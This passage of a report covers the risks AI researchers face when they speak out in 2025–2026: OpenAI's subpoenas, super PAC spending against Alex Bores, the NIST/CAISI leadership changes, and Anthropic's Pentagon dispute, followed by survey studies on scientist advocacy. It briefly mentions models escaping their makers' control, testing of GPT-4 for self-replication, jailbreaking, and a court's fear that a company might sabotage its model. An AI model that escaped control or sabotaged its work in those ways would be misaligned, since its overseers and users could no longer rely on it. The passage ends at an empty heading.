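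Encode objected and handed over nothing. Calvin says OpenAI never replied to the objection, while Kwon says the two sides' lawyers had civil exchanges before discovery closed. Johnston also avoided providing everything OpenAI asked for. Musk's case ended in May 2026, when a jury found that he had sued too late and the judge dismissed his claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The nonprofits' funding was irrelevant to whether he had missed the deadline.

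The dispute still hurt the groups. Calvin called it the most stressful period of his professional life. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance for Midas, but every insurer refused. At least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. An uninsured charity has to be more careful about what it publishes, since a single lawsuit could use up its savings. None of the groups has published its legal bills, so their total legal costs are unknown.

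Donors may also be wary of a group that has to reveal their names. In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*, the US Supreme Court unanimously accepted that demands for private donor information deter people from exercising their rights, according to Jenner & Block's summary. That case was about a government subpoena, so it doesn't directly restrict a company like OpenAI. But a donor who does business with OpenAI might well worry more about the company seeing their name than about a state official seeing it.

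### An objection from inside

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded on X the day Calvin published his account. Achiam's job was to promote the company's stated aim of making AI benefit all of humanity. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so was "possibly a risk to my whole career". He said he was speaking for himself and took no position on SB 53.

Achiam thought OpenAI should have learned from the dispute over its exit agreements, in which he considered Daniel Kokotajlo's conduct "genuinely heroic". He argued that the company must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one", and that it could lose people's trust if it even seemed to target "the little guy". He agreed that Musk was trying to harm OpenAI but said there was plenty of public material to fight him with.

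OpenAI did not fire him. Early in 2026 it disbanded his team, moved its seven members elsewhere and made him "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. In July he announced he would leave at the end of the month, after nearly nine years. He said he had no specific reason and had been thinking about leaving for a long time, according to 吕 (2026) in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧* ("OpenAI's chief futurist announces his departure"). 吕 describes the futurist post as largely nominal and says it took away his power to review new products before release.

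Achiam has not alleged retaliation. Four months passed between his post and the report of the reorganisation, and OpenAI had broken up other teams whose leaders had not criticised it over subpoenas, including Miles Brundage's. An employee who expected retaliation could still see it in this sequence. Achiam's case shows that a senior employee could publicly criticise the company and keep working there for most of a year, though someone more junior might not have had the same freedom.

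### Leading the Future and the RAISE Act

Alex Bores, a former computer engineer and a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, wrote the RAISE Act, one of the first state laws on frontier AI safety. The version that became law in December 2025 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Bores was also running for the Manhattan congressional seat of Representative Jerry Nadler, who was retiring.

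In November 2025 the super PAC Leading the Future made Bores its first target. A *super PAC* is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate its spending with a candidate. Leading the Future supports light regulation of AI and has raised over $100 million, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Its donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, as NOTUS' *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports. The super PAC spent roughly $8 million against Bores, mostly on advertisements.

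The group said it opposed Bores because the RAISE Act would hold back American AI. Some of its advertisements instead attacked him for having worked at Palantir, which supplies software to the immigration enforcement agency ICE. Bores says he left over that work. Lonsdale, who helped pay for the campaign, co-founded Palantir. These attacks make sense as a tactic because Democrats in Manhattan are more likely to reject a candidate over ICE than over safety plans for AI models.

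The attacks also made Bores famous. Nguyen (2026) called him a once-obscure assemblyman whom the feuding companies had turned into "the poster child for AI safety regulation". His campaign said it had never planned to make AI safety its main issue. Bores wrote in The Nation (2026) that the result of his race would show other politicians whether they could challenge the industry.

He lost on 23 June 2026. With 85% of the votes counted, Micah Lasher, another member of the state assembly, had 39% to his 35%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

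### What the loss can show

The money spent in support of Bores complicates the claim that industry money beat him. Leading the Future and its main opponent, Public First, together spent $21.3 million against and for him, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). If Leading the Future's share was about $8 million, Public First spent about $13 million, more than one and a half times as much. Wimbish (2026) reported in *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC* that another super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, had raised $5 million and bought advertisements for Bores in the last week. *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* (2026) put the total at $27 million.

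The attacks could have decided the race, since a swing of just over two points from Lasher to Bores would have reversed the result. But Lasher also had Nadler's support, and the field included other well-known candidates, including a member of the Kennedy family, so we can't tell from the final count whether the attacks made the difference. A poll comparing voters who had seen the advertisements with similar voters who hadn't would be better evidence.

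The result is even weaker evidence of what voters think of AI regulation. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so a voter who wanted strict AI laws could choose either man. Someone who rejected Bores over Palantir wasn't expressing an opinion about AI models.

The campaign could discourage other politicians from writing AI bills even if the advertisements changed few votes. A legislator in another state may notice only that Bores wrote an AI bill, that a super PAC spent millions against him, and that he lost. Bores saw the opposite effect and told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". He was still promoting a Democratic policy on AI in September, and he told Gioino that "even the questions that are being asked are up for grabs" (*Give the American people a say in how AI develops*, 2026).

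Leading the Future was more cautious in the autumn. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on general election races and still had $34 million in cash. The Intercept also reported that the group had moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog says this breaks federal disclosure rules, though nobody has yet established that it does.

### Safety money

In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which two former members of Congress, one from each party, had set up to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. By late June, groups that called themselves "pro-safety" and wanted more regulation had spent nearly $28 million on the year's elections, while "pro-innovation" groups such as Leading the Future had spent $22 million, according to Fortune (2026). The pro-innovation side was outspent in the primaries but had larger reserves.

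Critics object that an AI company shouldn't help choose the people who will regulate it, even if it asks for stricter rules. Anthropic could gain from rules that its smaller competitors find harder to follow. Its donation might also hurt the cause, because opponents could present a candidate worried about catastrophic risk as one AI company's candidate against another's. Anthropic defended the donation by saying that the other side already had far more money and that someone had to respond. This is a reasonable explanation, but Leading the Future's donors could give the same one for their next donation.

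Philanthropists influence policy less visibly. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, has been the largest funder of work on catastrophic AI risk. Its money comes mostly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which was paying AI specialists to work as fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics said that the programme steered lawmakers' attention towards distant catastrophes and towards licensing rules that would suit the leading companies. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic. Horizon denied pushing an agenda and said that its fellows held varied views.

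Congress has few technical experts of its own, and an office that accepts a fellow paid by an outside funder gets advice it couldn't otherwise afford. But the funder's interests affect which subjects the office gets free advice on. It may get a specialist in AI and catastrophic weapons for free but have to pay for a specialist in hiring discrimination.

The same money also supports research. In 2019 Open Philanthropy provided $55 million to start Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Helen Toner works. Such funding probably influences which questions researchers can afford to study more than what they conclude. The grant isn't evidence that the centre's findings are wrong or that the funder chose them. One of the centre's analysts, Lohn, has criticised the use of a single probability of catastrophe, and a funder that only wanted to spread alarm would be unlikely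 to ask for that criticism.

### Sacks and Clark

In October 2025 Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published an essay saying he was both optimistic about AI and deeply afraid of it. He compared people facing advanced AI to a child who turns on the bedroom light and finds that the shapes in the room are real creatures, not a pile of clothes. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Regulatory capture* here means getting rules written for a company's own benefit. Sacks also said Anthropic was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

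Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects. He wrote that working with start-ups had changed the company's views on regulation, and that it wanted a federal standard. A week later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue under $500 million from its main requirements.

Sacks was right that a company can profit from rules it campaigns for, and Anthropic had openly supported SB 53. His account of who was behind the state laws is much weaker, because Anthropic had declined to support the original version of SB 1047, the most prominent of the earlier state bills. SB 53's revenue threshold also protects the start-ups Sacks worried about, though a middle-sized company just above it could spend a larger share of its income on compliance than Anthropic does.

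Clark worked for a company that could benefit from his fear. His sincerity, like Coxon's, isn't evidence that the danger is real, but test results that people outside Anthropic can check would be. Sacks, a venture capitalist, had interests too, and that November The New York Times reported that he still held hundreds of investments in companies with ties to AI. The administration's later measures against Anthropic made the quarrel far more serious than an exchange of posts.

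### When an opinion becomes a label

Legislators' aides usually can't judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, so they look at who ran the test and who paid for it. This shortcut is sensible when funders choose the conclusions, but it works badly when researchers reach a conclusion first and then take money from people who agree with them, because the funding looks the same in both cases. As more money goes to two organised camps, fewer researchers have no ties to either, and aides have more reasons to ignore any finding they dislike.

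Campaigners apply the labels even more broadly. Bleeding the Future, a campaign backed by more than 50 activist groups, asks politicians to refuse money from Leading the Future and describes the super PAC as built by "ChatGPT & Palantir". The donors the campaign names are individuals, and many OpenAI employees have never given the super PAC anything. An OpenAI engineer who doubts that the RAISE Act would prevent disasters may now sound as if they are defending the donation from Brockman, the company's president. If they support the act, they are siding with a politician he paid to defeat.

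Kwon said that OpenAI's staff are free to disagree with the company about regulation, and some had publicly supported SB 1047 in 2024. It was easier then to treat such a disagreement as being about one bill. In 2026, a researcher whom Bores asked for technical advice had to consider that an opponent might call them part of Anthropic's campaign, even if they had never been connected with Anthropic and would have given Lasher the same advice.

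## Researchers and AI companies in conflict with the US government

A connection with Anthropic can hurt a researcher seeking a government job more than it would hurt a candidate for Congress. The Pentagon declared the company a security risk in February 2026. In April, the Commerce Department picked a former Anthropic employee to run the federal body that tests AI models, then dropped him within days.

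### Paul Christiano's appointment

The testing body began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration created in November 2023. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency known for careful measurement. Early in 2024, the department was preparing to make Paul Christiano the institute's head of AI safety. He had pioneered a method of training models on people's ratings of the models' answers and left OpenAI to found the Alignment Research Center.

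In March VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over the plan to hire Christiano. They reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism and *longtermism* (the view that the distant future should count heavily in today's decisions) would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source said the department had rushed his hiring and kept it quiet. Some people already suspected NIST of favouritism. In December lawmakers from both parties had criticised it for not announcing a competition for the institute's research grants, one of which might have gone to RAND, a think tank also linked to effective altruism.

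The story about the threats relied on "at least two sources with direct knowledge", all anonymous, and didn't make clear whether they worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to leave. After the appointment in April, Ars Technica looked for NIST employees who had publicly talked of resigning and found none, according to a copy of its article on NewsBlur. Even so, there probably were some objections, since federal scientists have good reasons not to attack a cabinet secretary's choice under their own names. But the word "mutiny", which appeared in The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, goes well beyond the evidence.

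The Daily Beast also wrote that Christiano predicted a "50/50" chance of AI wiping out humanity. He had given roughly even odds of "doom" soon after AI reached human level, but his definition of doom included futures in which people survive and AI systems are in charge. In a written breakdown, he put the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of powerful AI at 46%, and the chance that most people would die in that time at 20%, less than half the article's figure. He called the numbers guesses that often changed, and advised readers not to defer to them.

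Timnit Gebru accused Christiano, in cruder words, of making up numbers. Her co-author Emily Bender instead criticised the government, saying that Biden's executive order on AI had directed NIST to worry about "fantasy scenarios" and that Christiano's appointment followed from that. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists thought the same order supported the appointment. It told the institute to study chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and he considered Christiano "extremely qualified" for that work. He also sympathised with NIST's scientists, who were used to methodical measurement and now had to evaluate hypothetical risks.

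Christiano's job was to design and run tests of frontier models, especially for abilities that matter to national security. In 2023 the research centre he ran had helped test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and spread, and concluded that it was ineffective at this, even though Christiano himself gave high odds of disaster from AI. That is only one result, and perhaps an easy one, but it is better evidence of his objectivity as a tester than his guesses about the next decade are.

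His statements about extinction drew hostile press coverage and possibly a staff protest, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed him anyway.

### A new name and four directors

The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after President Trump took office. She had negotiated the agreements that let the institute test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). That month Fortune (2025) reported that NIST expected layoffs that might gut the institute. One critic, Jason Green-Lowe, said the savings "would be trivial" and the harm to national security immense. The expected cuts also covered the rest of NIST, so they are poor evidence that officials were punishing anyone for their opinions about AI.

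The change of mission was more clearly about opinions. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that people had used "the guise of national security" to justify censorship and regulation. Its new tasks included resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. It would still test models, together with the defence and intelligence agencies. Lutnick said companies wanted somewhere to ask "Is this a safe model?", but "we're not going to regulate it". Researchers who measured whether a model could help build a weapon could continue much the same work, but their employer no longer shared the view, if they held it, that a bad result should lead to a legal restriction.

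In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, as the centre's director. The administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. In Mitchell's (2026) *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, a Commerce official gave a milder account, thanking Burns for his willingness to serve and saying the department had decided to move in a different direction. The department appointed Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

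The official account gives no reason, so it doesn't contradict the report about Anthropic. The people who selected Burns almost certainly knew who his last employer was, so the most likely explanation is that someone more senior objected. There was a reasonable argument for caution, since Burns would have been testing the products of a company he had just left, and he might have held its shares. The usual remedies are to sell the shares and have a deputy handle that company's tests. The department hasn't said whether it considered either.

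No public evidence suggests that Burns's views on extinction counted against him. That may worry other researchers more than if they had, because being careful about what they say won't change where they have worked.

Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. Since then NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has also been the centre's acting head. ANSI (2026) describes him as a former dean of engineering at Purdue whose research included atomic force microscopy and human biomechanics. His case suggests that a career outside the AI dispute is no obstacle to leading the centre, though he got the role because he already ran NIST.

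The centre also stopped publishing its findings. In June the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials to ask about reports that somebody had ordered it to stop (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). It was still not publishing in November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They requested anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions. This account has as few sources as the story about Christiano, but it describes them as former officials who knew about the discussions, and anyone can confirm that the centre has stopped issuing reports.

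Critics fear that the White House could soften findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others hope that closer ties to the president will bring the centre more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. As with a company's review of a paper, the need for secrecy can justify removing dangerous passages from a report, but it doesn't explain blocking the report's publication.

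### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two sides then disagreed about what the military could do with Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

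On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the end of the week to allow unrestricted use of Claude. The company refused, and he designated it a *supply chain risk*, meaning a supplier whose products could endanger national security. The designation let the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid its contractors to use Claude in their work for the department. According to Brookings, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon soon after the talks with Anthropic broke down.

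The government had a serious argument. In a democracy, elected officials and courts decide what the armed forces may do, and a commander can't have a supplier's staff deciding mid-operation whether a request is acceptable. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, published on the conservative legal blog Legal Insurrection, Eastman (2026) treats it as central that the military need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. The buyer of an AI model is also unusually dependent on its maker, because nobody can take a model apart and confirm that it will obey in every situation.

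Anthropic's best answer is that "lawful" is a weak limit on a technology the law hasn't caught up with. A model can analyze millions of people's messages and movements, which no agency had the staff to do when legislators wrote the rules on surveillance. A company may also refuse to sell its product for a particular use, and the Pentagon may then buy from another supplier, as it did. That would have satisfied the government's interest in choosing its own suppliers. The ban imposed on contractors is harder to justify on those grounds, unless Claude might damage their systems.

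Courts have divided on this. The Pentagon had used two separate legal provisions, so Anthropic sued in two places. On 27 August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation, calling it "illegal and baseless" and "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In her view, the Pentagon had punished the company for criticising how it wanted to use AI.

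On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This fear is more speculative than the ruling makes it sound. Anthropic had stated its two limits openly and tried to write them into a contract, which makes secret sabotage seem less likely. But the court was judging whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable, and judges usually defer to the military on that question.

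The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April, which is also awkward for the Pentagon. It suggests that not everyone in the department considered Anthropic's products dangerous, though an agency of expert hackers may be able to use a model safely where an ordinary contractor can't.

The two rulings voided one designation and left the other in place. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal, and the Washington court delayed the formal effect of its decision. Near the end of 2026, the Pentagon was still entitled to exclude the company, even though the White House was accepting its promises on safety.

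Anthropic's conflict with the government extended beyond the Pentagon. In June the government imposed export controls so strict that the company took its leading models offline. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House said it had first threatened controls after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A person familiar with the administration's thinking complained that Anthropic had failed to "appreciate the ideological differences". Officials and the company also had to discuss *jailbreaking*, a technical problem in which users trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Axios reported in *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that far more agencies joined in than one source would have expected for a single technical issue, and that personality clashes made things worse. Access by a Chinese-linked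 organisation is a legitimate security concern, so these controls are weaker evidence of retaliation than the supply chain case.

### What researchers could conclude

All these measures penalized a company. There are no reports of a researcher being fined or losing a security clearance for saying that AI shouldn't run weapons by itself. But the San Francisco ruling is one of the few cases in this field in which a court, not just the person affected, has called something retaliation for speech.

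Anthropic could afford to refuse. The contract it lost was worth one ten-thousandth of the $2 trillion valuation expected from its stock market listing, although the ban on contractors must have cost it additional business. It also had the lawyers to fight in two courts at once, but still waited six months for its first victory on the merits. A university laboratory that depends on a Pentagon grant has neither advantage. Its director may well think of Anthropic and ask a professor to reconsider signing a letter against military uses of AI.

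Researchers at other companies could draw a similar lesson from OpenAI's contract. Managers who have just won military work from a competitor have a reason to discourage staff from publicly demanding the limits that competitor asked for, though whether any have done so is unknown. Burns is the clearest example of an individual who seems to have suffered because of the dispute, though the department hasn't confirmed the reason.

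### The accord of September 2026

Four days after the appeals court ruled against it, Anthropic and five other companies signed the Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the commitments as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. The commitments led to the companies' December promises about auditors.

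This made some opinions easier to express in Washington. Researchers who say that companies need outside auditors, or that models sometimes escape their makers' control, can now cite an agreement that the president signed after reports of such escapes. Trump has also asked his council of science advisers for a report on the risks. Predicting that AI will soon do its own research has also become more respectable. In November the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, renamed its AI programme "Super Intelligence Policy". In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Hammond wrote that true superintelligence had gone from "speculative futurism to an urgent question of national readiness". In 2024 a similar forecast was one reason Christiano was called a doomer.

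Hammond's phrase also shows how to make the forecast acceptable, by presenting it as a reason for the country to prepare. Telling the administration that the country should slow down or stop is still much harder. Coxon's temporary ban is incompatible with an accord under which companies are to press ahead. People who want binding rules have gained less than the ceremony implied. In October Trump named Jay Clayton and three other officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no statutory authority. The administration hasn't said how it will check that the companies keep their promises. The federal scientists best placed to do so work at the centre that no longer publishes.

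The accord's vocabulary also causes confusion. "Super Intelligence" is now the president's preferred term for AI in general, and the testing centre has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* refers to the products the centre tests as "commercial SI systems". Researchers and Senator Sanders's bill use the term much more narrowly, so anyone who supports his ban in a federal office now has to explain first that they don't mean products like ChatGPT.

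## What surveys and experiments show about speaking out

Some NIST scientists reportedly feared that Paul Christiano's intellectual ties would compromise the testing institute's objectivity. Scientists in other fields have similar fears about speaking publicly. *Advocacy*, a 2025 study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, describes two of them, that the public will stop trusting a scientist who campaigns and that fellow scientists will. The best-known experiments test only the effect on public trust.

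### Climate scientists who advocate policies

In summer 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University asked Americans to read about a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* gives the sample size as 1,235. Each participant saw a short biography and one of six randomly assigned versions of a Facebook post in which Wilson promoted an interview he had given. In the mildest version he described new evidence, and in others he discussed several policies, called for action in general, or backed a specific policy.

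In a study published in 2017, participants found Wilson about as credible when he argued for cutting emissions from coal-fired power plants as when he only reported findings. His credibility fell when he called for more nuclear power plants, though Eos describes the drop as slight.

One of Kotcher's co-authors listed the study's limits in The Conversation. Wilson was an older white man, and a woman might have had less freedom to advocate. Participants saw only the post, not the interview. They also rated all his statements as more scientific than political, so the experiment can't show what happens when a scientist takes a party's side. Simon Donner, a climate scientist who welcomed the findings in a commentary, warned colleagues not to take them as "a green light" to say anything they liked, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

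The nuclear result suggested that the choice of policy might matter more than whether a scientist advocates one. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 2,453 Americans. This time, Wilson wrote a newspaper article about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. He described only the dangers, or he also proposed either a mild policy, such as signs about hand-washing, or a controversial one, such as compulsory flu shots. Participants rated his credibility from 1 to 8.

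Proposing compulsory flu shots lowered his credibility by 0.38 points compared with describing the dangers of flu. On severe weather, both the mild and the controversial proposal raised his credibility by more than a quarter of a point. The mild climate proposal also raised it, while the controversial one made no difference, and neither marijuana proposal had a significant effect. With about 200 people in each of the 12 groups, the team could easily have missed small effects. The questionnaire also mistakenly had eight buttons but labels for only seven. Everyone saw the same faulty scale, so the mistake probably blurred the differences between groups more than it created them.

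### A journal that endorsed a candidate

Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, found a much larger loss of trust. The journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. In summer 2021, Zhang recruited 4,260 Americans and randomly showed half of them a summary of the endorsement and the other half a text about the journal's new visual design. He compared the two groups, leaving out people who supported neither Biden nor Donald Trump.

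Trump supporters who read about the endorsement rated Nature 0.85 standard deviations lower on being well informed than the comparison group did, and 0.63 lower on being unbiased. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread, and 0.85 is a very big effect in this kind of experiment.) When Zhang offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus, 37% of the Trump supporters in the comparison group asked for Nature's, but only 23% of those who had read about the endorsement did. Reading about the endorsement also lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. Biden supporters' trust in Nature barely rose, and hardly anyone changed their mind about the candidates.

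Zhang questioned each person once, so he couldn't tell how long the distrust lasted. He tested how people react to learning about an endorsement, so his results don't show how much damage Nature's endorsement did across the country, where many people never heard of it. The effect was two to three times as large among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who were sure it had happened. A journal that endorsed a candidate at every election might therefore lose less trust each time, although it would start with less.

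### Why the results differ

Zhang's explanation relies on Donner's idea that advocacy is a matter of degree. A scientist who backs a policy goes further than one who reports a finding, and one who tells people how to vote goes further still. The explanation fits the results, but the experiments also differed in other ways. Kotcher and Beall tested an invented individual, while Zhang tested a famous institution. Zhang also reported the two political camps separately, which makes a large difference to the size of the effect.

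His participants included about 1,540 Trump supporters, whose opinion of how well informed Nature was fell by 0.85, and 2,350 Biden supporters, whose opinion rose by 0.11. The average change across both groups was a fall of about 0.27 standard deviations. In Beall's experiment, credibility scores had a standard deviation of 1.42, so the 0.38 points that Wilson lost over flu shots also come to about 0.27. On average, then, a scientist who proposed compulsory flu shots lost roughly as much credibility as a journal that endorsed Biden. (The two teams asked different questions, so the match is only approximate.)

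Researchers can therefore face risks from advocating policies as well as from endorsing candidates. The two proposals that hurt Wilson were nuclear power and compulsory vaccination, which many people already strongly opposed. The risk seems to depend on whether the audience thinks the scientist has sided with its opponents, and endorsing a candidate almost guarantees that half the country will think so.

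The benefits of speaking out are less certain than the costs. In *Out of the labs and into the streets* (2025), Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron gave 2,856 Americans descriptions of an environmental scientist who endorsed or joined a climate protest. Reading these did not reduce support for oil and gas drilling, though the researchers had expected it to affect opinion. Kotcher's team measured whether people believed Wilson, which doesn't show whether he persuaded anyone.

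### Would an AI researcher fare the same?

The American public trusts AI scientists less than climate scientists, but opinion about AI scientists is less partisan. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) draws on national surveys of about 1,500 to 1,700 adults each. In February 2025, respondents rated the trustworthiness of AI scientists at 2.97 on a scale from 1 to 5, and that of scientists in general at 3.56. Climate scientists were rated 3.62 in November 2023. On an overall score for how people saw each field, liberals and conservatives were 1.32 points apart on climate science and 0.28 apart on AI.

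An October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026) also found that AI was not a polarised issue, although the parties' supporters differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. Both surveys predate the arguments of September 2026, when President Trump called fears about AI a hoax. If Republicans now hear a warning about AI as criticism of him, an AI researcher may be in a position more like Nature's than Wilson's.

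The low trust in AI scientists may also partly reflect how people see AI companies. Walter and colleagues found that people rated AI scientists worst on whether their work had unintended consequences, and some may have been thinking of the firms that sell chatbots. A poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter regulation, found that university AI researchers were among the sources Americans trusted for guidance on AI safety, while one in five Americans trusted nobody. A researcher who leaves a company for a university might gain credibility with the public, but the poll didn't test this.

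Evidence on warnings about AI itself is weaker. In July and August 2026 the consultancy Engagious held focus groups in which conservatives and liberals used dials to react to a script about AI risk. The first version cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) reports that liberals found these warnings fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face breach, which most participants had never heard of, and the script became much more persuasive.

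This suggests that an incident people can picture works better than the authority of a company boss. But Engagious didn't randomly assign people to the two scripts or report how many took part, and it changed other arguments between the rounds. It also tested the authority of chief executives, who have a greater commercial interest than researchers do, so the result may not apply to researchers.

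The survey from the March 2026 event at Harvard has similar problems. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment among 89 people rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. A talk apparently changes newcomers' views most. But the audience had chosen to come, and there was no comparison group. The survey also ended the same day, so the change may have faded within a week.

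None of these AI studies copied Kotcher's design, as a proper test would. In such a test, every participant would read the same warning from the same AI researcher, and the experimenters would randomly vary whether she also backed a law, had resigned over the issue, or had endorsed a candidate such as Alex Bores.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Timnit Gebru and her co-authors argued in their criticism of the 2023 pause letter that a focus on imaginary future minds was drawing attention away from what companies were already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a version of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society, or emphasised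 its benefits, then measured how worried participants were about various risks.

Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones, whichever headlines they saw. Those who saw headlines about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about harms such as bias. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes concluded that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense" of attention to present problems.

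That is good evidence against the idea that individual readers have a fixed supply of worry. It doesn't settle Gebru's complaint, because a legislature or a funder does have a fixed supply of time or money. A committee with one afternoon for AI may have to choose between hearing about biased hiring software and hearing about extinction. Testing this would require counting hearings, grants or newspaper articles over several years. Headlines in a survey are also much milder than months of coverage like the coverage after Jacob Coxon's resignation.

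People who want to mobilise the public have another reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme, while subjects closer to people's lives, such as jobs, relationships and mental health, raised more concern. The team includes professional campaigners, who know the practical problem well but also have a professional interest in the answer. A message's popularity also doesn't show whether it is true, so a researcher who thinks extinction is the main danger can't honestly present job losses as the main danger instead.

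### Abuse from strangers

Surveys of other fields give some idea of how bad harassment can get. In 2021 Nature surveyed 321 scientists who had spoken to the media about COVID-19. More than two thirds reported bad experiences after media appearances or social media posts, 22% had received threats of physical or sexual violence, and 15% had received death threats. Those who were attacked most often were also the most likely to say the experience had greatly affected their willingness to give interviews.

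In 2022 the magazine Science wrote to 9,585 researchers who had published on COVID-19, and 510 replied. Of these, 38% reported at least one kind of attack, from insults to threats. People who have been attacked have more reason to answer such a survey. If nobody who ignored the email had been attacked, the true rate would be only 2%. The true rate is presumably well above that, but we can't tell from the survey by how much. In a 2023 survey of 468 climate scientists by the campaign group Global Witness, 39% reported online abuse.

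These figures can't be used to estimate the risks of speaking out about AI. The pandemic closed schools and businesses, and scientists who appeared on television became targets for anger about it. AI hasn't yet disrupted daily life in that way. The surveys also concern abuse by strangers. Climate scientists at universities don't usually work for oil companies, but most of the AI researchers who say they suffered for speaking out were in dispute with an employer.

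### What AI researchers have told surveys

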